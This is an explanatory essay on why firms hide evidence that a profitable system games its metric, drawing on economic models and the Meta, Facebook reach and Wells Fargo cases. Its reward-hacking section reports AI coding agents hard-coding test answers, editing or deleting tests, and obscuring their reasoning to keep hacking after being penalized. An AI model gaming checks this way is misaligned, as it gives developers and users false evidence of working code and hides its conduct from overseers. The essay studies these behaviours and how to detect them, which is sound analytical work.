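# Why organizations suppress evidence that a profitable system is gaming its objective

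## What it means to game an objective, and what counts as suppressing the evidence

Gaming an objective means raising the number that people use to judge a system, or the staff who run it, without achieving what the number stands for. Teachers, hospital managers, bank staff and engineers have all done it, and software does it too. When the number also brings in money, whoever discovers the gaming has a reason to keep quiet. Staff at Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened accounts customers had not asked for, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software cut emissions during official tests. In both companies, people who knew kept the evidence from others who could have acted on it. Companies that train or sell AI models now face a similar problem, because a model can score highly on a task it has not done.

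A system's objective is what the people responsible for it want it to achieve, and its metric is the measurement that stands in for that objective. In an emergency department the objective is prompt treatment. The British government's metric for English hospitals was whether they saw patients within four hours of admitting them. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, from the Independent Social Research Foundation, recounts what the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found about how hospitals met the target. Managers drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations elsewhere while performance was being measured. They kept patients queuing in ambulances until they were sure of seeing them in time, so that the four hours started later. They put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Some of this improved care, since the extra staff did treat people, which is part of why gaming is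 hard to spot from the figures alone.

Those managers knew what they were doing, but gaming does not require intent. A computer program also games a metric when it raises its score in a way nobody foresaw.

### Goodhart's law and the pull of the measured task

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, first published in 1975, Goodhart (1984) reviewed a new approach to monetary policy that the British authorities had adopted in 1971 and then had trouble operating. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people know the law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Strathern (1997),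 in *‘Improving ratings’*).

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a metric can fail to track a goal. The simplest is statistical. If a metric equals the goal plus random noise, picking the highest scorers also selects for luck, and they will disappoint later even though nobody has misbehaved. Second, a relationship between metric and goal that held in the ordinary range may fail at extreme values. Third, an intervention can break the link between them, as when a teacher raises grades without pupils learning any more. Fourth, someone with different goals who knows which metric counts can manipulate it directly. This last case is close to Campbell's law, which holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Most gaming in organizations is of this kind, but because of the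 statistical case, a disappointing result after a high score does not prove gaming.

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, gave the organizational version of this problem its best-known title in 1975 with *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was a university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the problem mathematically. An agent (the employee) divides effort among several tasks, and a principal (the employer) can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured tasks makes the agent work harder, but it also draws effort away from the others.

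A small example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose a call-centre worker will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how the hours are split between closing calls, which the company counts, and diagnosing faults on the customer's line, which it cannot count. The value of the day's work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so neither is worth anything alone. On a fixed wage, the manager asks for four hours of each, and the value is 4 × 4 = 16. The company then adds a bonus for every closed call. Only closing calls earns extra pay, so the worker spends all eight hours on it. The metric doubles and the value falls to 8 × 0 = 0. If a more conscientious worker kept one hour for diagnosis, the metric would rise by 75 percent while the value fell from 16 to 7, and a manager who saw only the call count would think the bonus a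 success.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result behind the example. When an essential task can't be measured and competes with a measured task for the same effort, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the agent does not mind risk. When doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both, and the best bonus in the model is larger. Some metrics are therefore worth rewarding, but the result is a reason to check what else the same people were supposed to be doing.

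Nobody in the call centre has broken a rule, either. But the same incentive can lead people to break rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

### Reward hacking

In much of modern AI training, a model attempts a task, an automatic scorer or another model marks the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The mark is called the reward, and it is a metric in the sense above, with all the weaknesses of one. Reward hacking is gaming by an AI model: the model earns a high training reward or test score without doing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly defines it as an unexpected and undesirable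 strategy that scores highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey, attributes it to compressing a complex objective into a single score. Many different behaviours then receive the same score, and training pushes the model towards whichever of them is easiest to produce.

An online shop's program should give 10 percent off orders above $100 but by mistake gives it on every order. Three automated tests check the program: an order of $80 should cost $80, one of $120 should cost $108, and one of $200 should cost $180. Only the first test fails. The shop asks an AI coding model to make the tests pass. A proper fix would make the discount start above $100. A reward hack would add a line that charges $80 when the order is exactly $80. All three tests would then pass, but a customer with a $60 order would still pay $54. A cruder hack would delete the failing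 test.

Both hacks occur in practice. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which a model could easily write the expected answers into its code or edit the test files. They saw explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *SpecBench*. One agent's "compiler", which should have translated code into a form a computer can run, was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs.

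Zhao and colleagues also offer a way to put a number on the distance between metric and objective. Each of their 30 programming tasks has two sets of tests. The agent sees the first, which checks features one at a time; it never sees the second, which combines the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test asks for both in one query. The reward-hacking gap is

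Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

An agent that passes every visible test and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as gaming. That definition is slightly too broad if gaming implies a trick, because a programmer who honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together will also show a gap. Weaker models, which we would expect to fail this way, had larger gaps. The gap shows that the visible test score overstates how well the code works, but somebody has to read the code to find out why.

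Some signs of gaming are fairly reliable. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, lists code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test files. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), some test files require two different outputs for the same input. No program can pass all of those tests without gaming them, so a perfect score is evidence of a hack.

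### Who gains from the score

The call-centre worker games the metric for the bonus, but an AI model gets no bonus and no share of what its maker earns from selling it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, so "reward" is a misleading word for it. Rogero describes early systems that found high-scoring behaviours more or less by accident and kept them because they scored well. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI and conclude that a trained model will neglect the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. Their argument requires only that the model behave as if it were maximizing a mixture of the evaluator's score and the developer's true objective, whether or not it wants anything.

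The main difference from human gaming is that the money goes to the AI lab that trained the model, or to the firm that sells a service built on it. In a sales scandal, the person who fakes a sale often has the same reason to hide it as to do it. With an AI model, training produces the gaming, while revenue, launch dates and reputation give people in the company a reason to suppress the evidence. An engineer who reports a reward hack need not accuse a colleague of fraud, which should make reporting easier. But people in the company may still suffer if the fix lowers an advertised score or delays a product.

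A model can also make evidence harder to find. Rogero notes that when developers penalize a model because its written reasoning contains plans to hack, it can learn to obscure the reasoning and keep hacking. This is a detection problem, and it becomes suppression only if people in the company know about it and keep presenting the clean-looking reasoning as proof of good behaviour.

### Five forms of suppression

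Suppression is any act or deliberate omission that keeps evidence of gaming from people who could act on it. Suppose an AI lab sells the model that wrote the one-line discount patch and advertises the share of coding tests the model passes. The lab could suppress evidence of gaming in any of the following ways, listed from mildest to most severe.

| Form | What it looks like at the lab | Records that would show it |
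|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Staff suspect that many passes are hollow and could run hidden tests cheaply, but choose not to | Messages voicing the suspicion; a proposed check that managers dropped without a technical reason |
| Explaining away | A manager sees the patch and calls it a quirk of one test, without checking others | A succession of excuses, each of which a quick check would have refuted |
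| Not escalating | A team accepts that the problem is real and keeps it from anyone with the authority to stop sales | A detailed finding in the team's files and a vague or missing line in the report upward |
| Refusing a fix | Executives reject a workable repair because the advertised score would fall, and leave the score up | Minutes that give lost revenue as the reason, beside unchanged claims to customers |
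| Hiding or destroying evidence | Someone deletes logs, alters a report or gives customers or regulators a false account | Gaps in backups; drafts that differ from the final version; instructions to delete |

The order reflects how much people know and how far they go to stop others from knowing, not how much harm they cause. Failing to look for ten years can hurt more customers than deleting one file. The mild forms also tend to leave the least evidence, since a test that nobody ran produces no results.

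No company can check everything, so not investigating counts as suppression only when people had a specific reason for suspicion and an affordable way to test it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Refusing to fix a problem is an ordinary business decision if the company tells those affected what it has decided and why, but it becomes suppression if the people who refused keep the evidence to themselves.

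### Telling suppression from innocent explanations

Much of what looks like suppression from outside is something else, such as honest error. Accounting researchers use the word surrogation for treating a measure as if it were the thing measured. For example, a manager may come to believe that the satisfaction survey is customer satisfaction, and so have nothing to hide. To separate error from suppression, an investigator needs a dated record of who received which evidence, because warnings look much clearer in hindsight. What people did next also helps distinguish the two. Someone who has made an honest mistake will usually correct the figure on learning of it. Honest mistakes should also sometimes cost the company money, so error is a poor explanation if every doubtful call over several years went in the profitable direction.

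Informed people can also disagree about whether something is gaming. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of a coding agent that changes which tests run, which may be cheating or a legitimate adjustment for compatibility. Gabor and colleagues found an AI judge highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases, but that leaves the ambiguous ones open to argument. In a real disagreement, both sides can see the data, the reasons are technical and written down, and the doubters can say what result would change their minds. If a quick test would settle the matter, they run it. It is a bad sign when the critic's data never reaches the person making the decision, or when the standard of proof rises each time the critic meets it.

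Confidentiality is harder to judge because it keeps evidence from people, often for good reason. A company may have to protect customers' personal data, and publishing a working exploit could help others cheat the same test. We can judge confidentiality by whether the evidence still reaches someone who can act on it. A lab that withholds the details of an exploit from the public, but gives its board and any affected customers an accurate account, has not suppressed the finding. If the lab publishes its good test results in full and withholds only the bad ones as too sensitive to share, it is probably using confidentiality to protect sales.

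## When hiding the problem pays better than fixing it

A lab that withholds only its bad results is betting that the sales it protects are worth more than the trouble it will face if someone finds out. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime as this kind of calculation in 1968, and his analysis also applies to a company that discovers its profitable system is gaming its objective. The company can disclose the problem and lose revenue, or hide it and risk a larger penalty.

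### A model of the choice

Four quantities decide which option pays better:

- *B* is the profit that disclosure would end, counted from now until the problem would otherwise have come out.
- *D* is the penalty after disclosure, such as fines, refunds and lost customers.
- *F* is the penalty if the company hides the problem and someone catches it. It includes any profit the company then has to hand back.
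- *p* is the probability that someone catches it.

A company that discloses loses D. A company that hides keeps B and pays F with probability p, so on average it ends up with B − pF. Hiding pays when B − pF is greater than −D, which rearranges to

B + D > pF.

Dividing both sides by F gives a break-even probability of (B + D)/F. Hiding the problem pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below this break-even point. The table shows this probability for an invented company, with amounts in millions of dollars.

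| Situation | B | D | F | Hiding pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 100 | 40% |
| The product earns twice as much | 60 | 10 | 100 | 70% |
| The penalty for getting caught doubles | 30 | 10 | 200 | 20% |
| The regulator forgives companies that disclose | 30 | 0 | 100 | 30% |
| The penalty for getting caught is small | 30 | 10 | 35 | 114% |
| Companies that disclose get no discount | 30 | 100 | 100 | 130% |

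In the last two rows the break-even probability is above 100 percent, so hiding pays even when detection is certain. A larger fine would solve the problem of the small penalty, but not the lack of a discount for disclosure. If a company pays the same amount whether it confesses or gets caught, the break-even probability is 1 + B/F, which stays above 100 percent however large F becomes. Such a fine may still deter the company from gaming, but it gives no one a reason to confess afterward.

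The model treats a company as a single decision-maker with no conscience who cares only about average outcomes. Real managers sometimes disclose problems at a loss because they think they should, and a cautious board may prefer a small certain loss to a small chance of ruin. But the inequality still measures the financial incentive to hide the problem, which conscience and caution would have to outweigh.

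### Meta's income from scam ads

Outsiders rarely see a company make this calculation, but internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, come close to showing it. The news agency Reuters described them in November 2025 (the story is on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta staff had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 percent of the company's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. In a November 2024 document, they estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a well-known brand or public figure. Elsewhere they wrote that fines for scam ads were certain and could reach $1 billion.

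Meta's staff were deciding how strictly to vet advertisers before a regulator forced them to, so voluntary enforcement replaces disclosure in the model. Let B be $3.5 billion, F be $1 billion and D be zero, since any penalty for coming forward would only make waiting more attractive. The break-even probability is 350 percent, so even certain detection would not deter the company without a larger fine or a smaller profit. In the November document, Meta staff made the same comparison and concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulatory action was imminent. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that this was company policy.

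B is profit, however, which may be less than the revenue from these ads. If Meta kept less than $1 of every $3.50 they brought in, a $1 billion fine that was certain to come would outweigh six months of them. Showing an ad costs Meta about the same whoever bought it, so removing one saves very little. But when a scammer drops out of Meta's ad auction, the next bidder takes the slot. If that bidder paid 80 cents for every dollar the scammer would have paid, Meta would lose only $0.7 billion in six months. A certain fine of $1 billion would then deter it, provided the fine arrived within about nine months. Whether such a fine would work therefore depends heavily on how much of the money replacement advertisers would have supplied, which Reuters does not report.

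The fine may also be much larger than Meta's staff expected. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025 (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026), so the fine could exceed $12 billion. With F at $12 billion and B at $3.5 billion, waiting six months pays only if the chance of a fine is below 29 percent. Waiting two years, with $14 billion of revenue at stake, would pay even if the fine were certain.

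Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, and the Commission may settle on much less than the maximum. The European fine also concerns European users, while the $3.5 billion comes from the whole world, so a company could clean up its ads in Europe and go on earning elsewhere. Meta's executives proposed a similar plan to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon.

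Penalties can also come from other sources. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement with American states worth up to $16.7 billion, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta settlement could reshape social media addiction litigation* (2026). That case concerned the risks of heavy social media use by teenagers, but a company that can face a bill of that size has reason to doubt a $1 billion estimate. Facebook users are also suing over scam ads, arguing that Meta broke a contractual promise to combat fraud. They have asked an appeals court to let the claims proceed, as Dinzeo (2026) reports in *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims*. In another scam-ads suit, Meta argues that its terms never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

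### How Meta limited its own enforcement

According to the documents Reuters saw, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the chance of fraud at 95 percent or more. If those estimates are accurate, a group of 100 advertisers rated at 90 percent contains about 90 fraudsters, and all 100 would have kept their accounts. Some caution is reasonable because a wrongful ban can ruin a small business. But at 95 percent there are 19 fraudsters for every honest advertiser, so the threshold makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser does as much damage as letting 19 fraudsters stay.

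Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more to win an ad auction. These "penalty bids" reduced the number of scam ads but raised Meta's income from each one that still ran. Stone said that in testing they reduced scam reports and slightly lowered Meta's total ad revenue.

Meta also limited how much revenue it would give up. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could take no action that would cost more than 0.15 percent of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. That is less than 4 percent of the $3.5 billion from the legally riskiest scam ads, and the limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

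Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number, but declined to give it. Meta planned to cut the share to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams or because users have given up reporting them. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

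Meta's experience in China is better evidence of whether it could have done more. The Chinese government bans Facebook but lets local companies advertise on it to foreigners. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of its $18 billion in Chinese ad sales came from scams and other banned content. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut that share to 9 percent. Then, after what one document describes as a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", Meta told the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. But the team had shown that Meta could halve the share within months. At 2024 sales, that reduction of ten percentage points equaled about $1.8 billion a year.

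### In what sense a scam ad is gaming

Stone told Reuters that users, legitimate advertisers and Meta itself do not want scam ads. If we take that as the objective, Meta's ad system should connect people with real businesses, and clicks and revenue are metrics for how well it does so. Because Meta sells ads to earn revenue, the system may still seem to be doing its job when it takes fraudsters' money.

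Meta's software chooses ads by estimating what each user is interested in, and it counts a click as a sign of interest, so a person who clicks on an ad for a fake investment is likely to see more of them. Each click and each payment from the scammer raises the metric, while the user moves closer to losing their savings. The fraudsters, not the software, intend this harm, and they learn which ads get past the filters.

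If Meta's leaders privately wanted only the revenue, the system would be achieving its objective rather than gaming it, and the company would be profiting from fraud while telling the public otherwise. The documents Reuters describes contain evidence for both readings, since some managers congratulated staff for reducing scams while others worried about the revenue.

### Facebook's "potential reach"

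Meta, then called Facebook, had faced a similar choice in 2018. Advertisers setting up a campaign saw a "Potential Reach" figure, presented as a number of people, but the software counted accounts. According to the federal appeals court opinions by Thomas and Forrest (2024) in *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, there were always more accounts than people because some people have several accounts, clubs and businesses have their own, and some accounts are fake. Each duplicate raised the figure without adding anyone who could see the ad.

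Most of the public evidence about the company's internal debate comes from *Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2021), which quotes emails that Cohen Milstein, the law firm for a group of advertisers, obtained in their lawsuit. In September 2017 an outside analyst pointed out that the potential reach figures exceeded the census population. Yaron Fidler, the metric's product manager, and his team investigated and built a model that detected when several accounts belonged to one person. Using it would have lowered the worldwide figure by about 10 percent.

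Colleagues objected that the correction would cost too much. Employees put the loss at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and one study found that dropping the metric would cost 8 to 9 percent of revenue. Fidler agreed that the impact was significant but called it "revenue we should have never made", since the data behind it were wrong. Alex Schultz, a senior executive, blocked the proposal at a meeting in April 2018. Another executive complained to Schultz afterwards that they had left Fidler without support and that the existing estimates were "deeply wrong".

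In June Fidler suggested the simpler correction of replacing "people" with "accounts". David Fischer, the chief revenue officer, answered that the market liked the idea of reaching real people and that the change would be costly. Fidler gave way and wrote that the company should keep "people", although nobody had worked out what the word was worth. Later that year his team found that the figure also included users who had not seen an ad in the past 30 days. An engineer estimated that these users inflated the figure by 15 to 50 percent. Fidler called this error "a lawsuit waiting to happen". He had left by the time the company corrected it in March 2019, several months after advertisers sued.

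When a court unsealed some of the emails in 2021, Facebook said the allegations were without merit (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook sold ads based on 'wrong data,' manager claimed*). It also complained that the lawyers had cherry-picked old messages from a team working through a problem (quoted in Hendrix, 2021, *Unredacted Facebook emails expose internal deliberations on how to handle scandals*). Cohen Milstein did choose the quotations, and the public version of its filing contains court-approved redactions.

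Facebook (2021) argued its full case in a court filing. It said it had improved the potential reach metric several times and had rejected some changes because they would have made the estimate less accurate. It also said advertisers used potential reach to choose an audience but set their budgets by other figures, including a forecast of daily results on the same page. They paid for clicks or for the ads that people saw, never for potential reach. Facebook also cited a survey by the advertisers' own expert, in which nearly half of the participants raised their budgets after seeing a lower estimate.

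That survey result is awkward for the advertisers, whose claim for damages depends on the inflated figure having led them to spend more. In their favor, Cohen Milstein cites Facebook's own customer survey, in which 91 percent of advertisers said they used potential reach, and an internal document that describes it as "arguably the single most important number" in the tool for creating ads. The argument about accuracy is stronger for removing duplicates than for changing the label. If the model for spotting duplicates was unreliable, Facebook had a technical reason to reject it, and the dispute with Fidler could have been honest. But labelling the figure as a count of accounts could not have made the estimate less accurate, and the objection Fischer gave was commercial.

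No jury has yet decided any of this. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025) said the plaintiffs would prove that 11 million advertisers had overpaid by billions of dollars. The trial did not go ahead because Meta asked in August 2025, weeks before it was due to start, to send most of the claims to private arbitration. Judge James Donato refused in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Arbitration* (2025) because Meta had waited seven years to ask. Meta appealed, and the appeal was pending in spring 2026 with no hearing date, according to MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid*. Cohen Milstein's *Facebook User Reach Litigation* lists no later ruling.

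The appeal matters a great deal for F. Cohen Milstein estimated in 2021 that the median advertiser had lost no more than $32, and hardly anyone would go to arbitration over that amount. The appeals court allowed a class action, in which one case covers everybody, because it likewise found that small losses do not give individuals enough incentive to sue. If Meta can split the class into separate claims, it will avoid most of the penalty without anyone deciding whether the advertisers were right.

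### How the law can change the calculation

Raising F, the obvious remedy, can discourage a company from looking for problems. Jennifer Arlen, a legal scholar, showed why in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). When a company is liable for its employees' crimes, internal policing lowers the company's expected fines because it deters some crimes. But it also raises them because it produces records that help the government discover the crimes that remain.

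Suppose employees commit ten violations a year and the government discovers 20 percent of them, so the company pays two fines. An internal audit would cut the violations to six, but its records would help the government discover 50 percent of them, and the company would pay three fines. The audit would also save $3 million a year by catching waste. If each fine is $1 million, the audit adds $1 million in fines and saves $3 million, so the company audits. If the government raises the fine to $10 million, the audit loses the company $7 million a year. The company stops auditing, and violations rise from six to ten.

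The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. If the audit had cut violations to three, the company would have expected only 1.5 fines, and a heavier fine would have given it more reason to audit. Arlen's result applies to some companies and some penalties, and she considered remedies such as lower fines for companies that police themselves. In the potential reach case, Fidler's team did the analysis that the advertisers' lawyers now quote against the company. A manager who followed that lawsuit might conclude that it is safer not to commission such an analysis.

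Another option is to lower D. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell imagined someone who has broken the law and must decide whether to confess. If the chance of getting caught is 25 percent and the fine is $100 million, the expected fine is $25 million. If the regulator charges slightly less than that for confessing, the violator will confess. Anyone thinking of breaking the law still expects to pay about $25 million, so the discount barely weakens deterrence, and the regulator need not spend money investigating those who come forward. The theory doesn't show how well such discounts work in practice, but it explains why a regulator might rationally go easier on a company that confesses.

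Self-reporting credit should work best for violations that are over, and worst for a profitable product that is still on sale. Kaplow and Shavell's violator has already banked the profit, so B, the future profit lost by confessing, is zero. In the hide-or-disclose model, a company will confess only if D, the penalty after disclosure, is less than pF − B, the expected fine minus that future profit. If the expected fine is $25 million and the future profit is $30 million, D must be below −$5 million. Even complete forgiveness would leave the company better off hiding, and the regulator would have to pay it more than $5 million to confess.

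A government can also order companies to disclose what they know, but A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell found in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that such an order can reduce how much companies know. For example, a product might be equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and testing it might cost $10 million. The product would earn $100 million if customers learned it was safe, $20 million if they learned it was dangerous, and $60 million if nobody had tested it. A company that must disclose the result can expect to earn $50 million if it tests (the average of $100 million and $20 million, minus the cost of the test) and $60 million if it doesn't, so it does better by not testing.

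Without the duty, the company can publish a good result and stay silent about a bad one. If customers take silence to mean that nobody ran a test, the company receives $100 million after a good result and $60 million after a bad one. The average, less the $10 million test, is $70 million, so the company tests. If customers grow suspicious of silent companies and pay them less, a good result becomes more valuable by comparison. Voluntary disclosure therefore leads to more tests, although companies hide some of the bad results, whereas a duty to disclose every result may stop them from testing at all. The duty is still the better rule where companies would test anyway, for instance because engineers need the results to build the product.

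Lawmakers can avoid this problem by requiring companies to look for risks as well as disclose them. The European law that Meta may have broken does this by making large platforms assess the risks their services create. The European Commission alleges, among other things, that Meta did not adequately analyse how scam ads spread or how severe the risk was. Under such a rule, failing to investigate is itself a violation, although a regulator still has to judge whether an investigation was serious.

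### The manager whose bonus comes first

All these remedies act on the company, but the person who decides whether to hide a problem is usually a manager, who receives only a small share of the profit and of any penalty. Suppose B is $20 million, D is $10 million, F is $100 million and the chance of getting caught is 50 percent. Hiding the problem saves the company $30 million but costs it $50 million on average, so it should disclose. Now suppose the manager who finds the problem will receive a $200,000 bonus this year if the product's figures hold up. If the problem comes out, it will probably take four years. The manager has a 40 percent chance of still working there then, and would lose $500,000 in pay and prospects if so. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $500,000, or $100,000. On average, hiding the problem therefore gains the manager $100,000 and loses the company $20 million.

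Raising the company's fine to $1 billion would not change the manager's calculation. Delay matters more, and it can easily exceed four years. The executives who kept the word "people" did so in 2018, and if Meta ever pays damages for that choice, the shareholders of 2027 or later will bear the cost. A clawback recovers pay already awarded, and it can apply to a manager who has since left. In the example, a rule that recovered the whole bonus whenever the problem came out would add $100,000 to the expected loss and exactly cancel the gain from hiding.

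The manager can make this calculation without being greedy or even fully aware of it. Someone with a quarterly target can put off a difficult report until the next quarter, then put it off again. Sales goals at Wells Fargo gave managers a reason to do that for years.

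## How Wells Fargo's managers explained away evidence of fake accounts

Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran its branches, kept raising its sales goals until 2013. Its leaders divided each year's goal among regions, branches and individual bankers, and expected only about half the regions to meet their goals. Some bankers made up the shortfall by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The Los Angeles Times's *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of these accounts at up to 2.1 million, but lawyers for former executives have criticized the method behind that estimate, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

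In September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to settle official investigations. Seven months later, its independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which traced what managers had known. The directors' lawyers had interviewed 100 people and searched 35 million documents.

### What the managers were protecting

The metric behind the goals was cross-sell, the average number of the bank's products that a customer household held. Wells Fargo reported it every quarter. A rising figure suggested to investors that profits would grow, because a household that keeps its savings, credit card and mortgage at one bank is harder for a rival to win over, and selling to an existing customer usually costs less than finding a new one. But an empty savings account raised the figure as much as a mortgage did. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank from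 2007, had warned in a 2004 email that watching one metric alone would encourage "low value, unfunded bad cross sell".

The fake accounts earned very little. FTI Consulting, a data firm working for the directors, examined accounts from May 2011 to July 2015 that customers had never put money into. Only 1.7 percent of them incurred fees that the bank did not refund, and the bank generally closed such accounts within 60 to 90 days. FTI could not tell which ones customers had authorized, and it did not count any resulting overdraft fees on customers' other accounts.

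FTI also recalculated cross-sell after removing the empty accounts, along with other accounts and credit cards that might have been fake. This never lowered the figure, which was 6.16 in late 2013, by more than 0.04 in any quarter. Even a change that small could matter to investors, because it erased the growth reported for the last quarter of 2012. FTI still counted accounts that customers had funded but did not need, so the sales goals may have inflated the metric by more than the recalculation shows.

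In the hide-or-disclose model, B was much larger than the fees from fake accounts. Tolstedt and her colleagues feared that lower goals or stricter checks would reduce genuine sales too. One witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending a January sales campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. The division's leaders tolerated low-quality accounts even though they cost the bank money.

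### Evidence from the branches

In the summer of 2002, internal investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had cheated during a sales promotion. Tellers had claimed credit for referrals they had not earned, and staff had issued debit cards without customers' consent. The tellers said their managers had told them to do it or had supported it. The bank's insurance against dishonest employees would normally have required it to dismiss everyone involved. Several people lost their jobs or resigned, and the bank persuaded the insurer to make an exception for the rest.

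Patricia Callahan, then head of human resources, learned of the case, as did John Stumpf, who became chief executive in 2007. Callahan later remembered it as young employees gaming a bonus scheme, with no effect on customers. Most of her colleagues also remembered the referral credits and forgot the debit cards. Over the following decade, Callahan generally interpreted new reports of gaming in light of that memory.

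A task force responded to the 2002 cases by planning more training and strict punishment, but the cases kept multiplying. In August 2004 a manager in the investigations group wrote a report on why. Gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to 223. Staff felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared being fired if they missed them. Two other banks had greatly reduced dismissals for gaming by changing their incentive schemes. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its sales goals.

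This report reached the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and staff in the Community Bank. In December the task force sent Tolstedt and Callahan a memo about its work that left out the report's content. The directors found no evidence that anyone pursued the recommendations, and Wells Fargo abolished the goals twelve years later.

Wells Fargo dealt with offenders one at a time. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had resigned or lost their jobs. Most had admitted the misconduct, and they often blamed pressure to sell but seldom mentioned bonuses. People facing dismissal have a reason to blame their employer, and the lawyers did not choose the files at random. But the bonuses were indeed small. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Hundreds of employees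 had given the bank the same explanation for the cheating, but nobody had put their accounts together. The bank kept replacing the people it dismissed with recruits who faced the same kind of goals.

### Objections from the regions

The Community Bank measured the quality of its sales by tracking the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. This funding rate fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, so the share of empty or nearly empty accounts at least doubled. The funding rate then rose above 95 percent by 2016.

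Staff also gamed the funding rate. Bankers moved a customer's money, or their own, into a new account to make it look as if the customer had used it, a practice the bank called simulated funding. Because these accounts counted as funded, the true rate in 2012 was even lower than the reported one. Possible cases peaked in early 2012 and again in the third quarter of 2013, then fell steadily until mid-2015, so fake deposits probably do not explain the recovery.

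Managers treated the falling rate as an unavoidable part of doing business, which they called "slippage". Pam Conboy, who ran Arizona, told a district manager to keep branches above the minimum of 87.5 percent and warned of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100. Conboy took Arizona from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, and Wells Fargo's directors found that Tolstedt held her up as a model for other regions.

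Other regional leaders objected. Lisa Stevens, on the West Coast, was the most outspoken. She and her team argued that the goals were producing bad sales and unethical behaviour. They and others pointed out that each year's goal built on the previous year's sales, which already included many junk accounts. Suppose a region sells 1,000 accounts in a year but customers want only 800, so 200 are junk. If the goal rises by 10 percent a year and demand stays at 800, bankers must open 300 junk accounts the next year and 410 the year after, more than double the original number.

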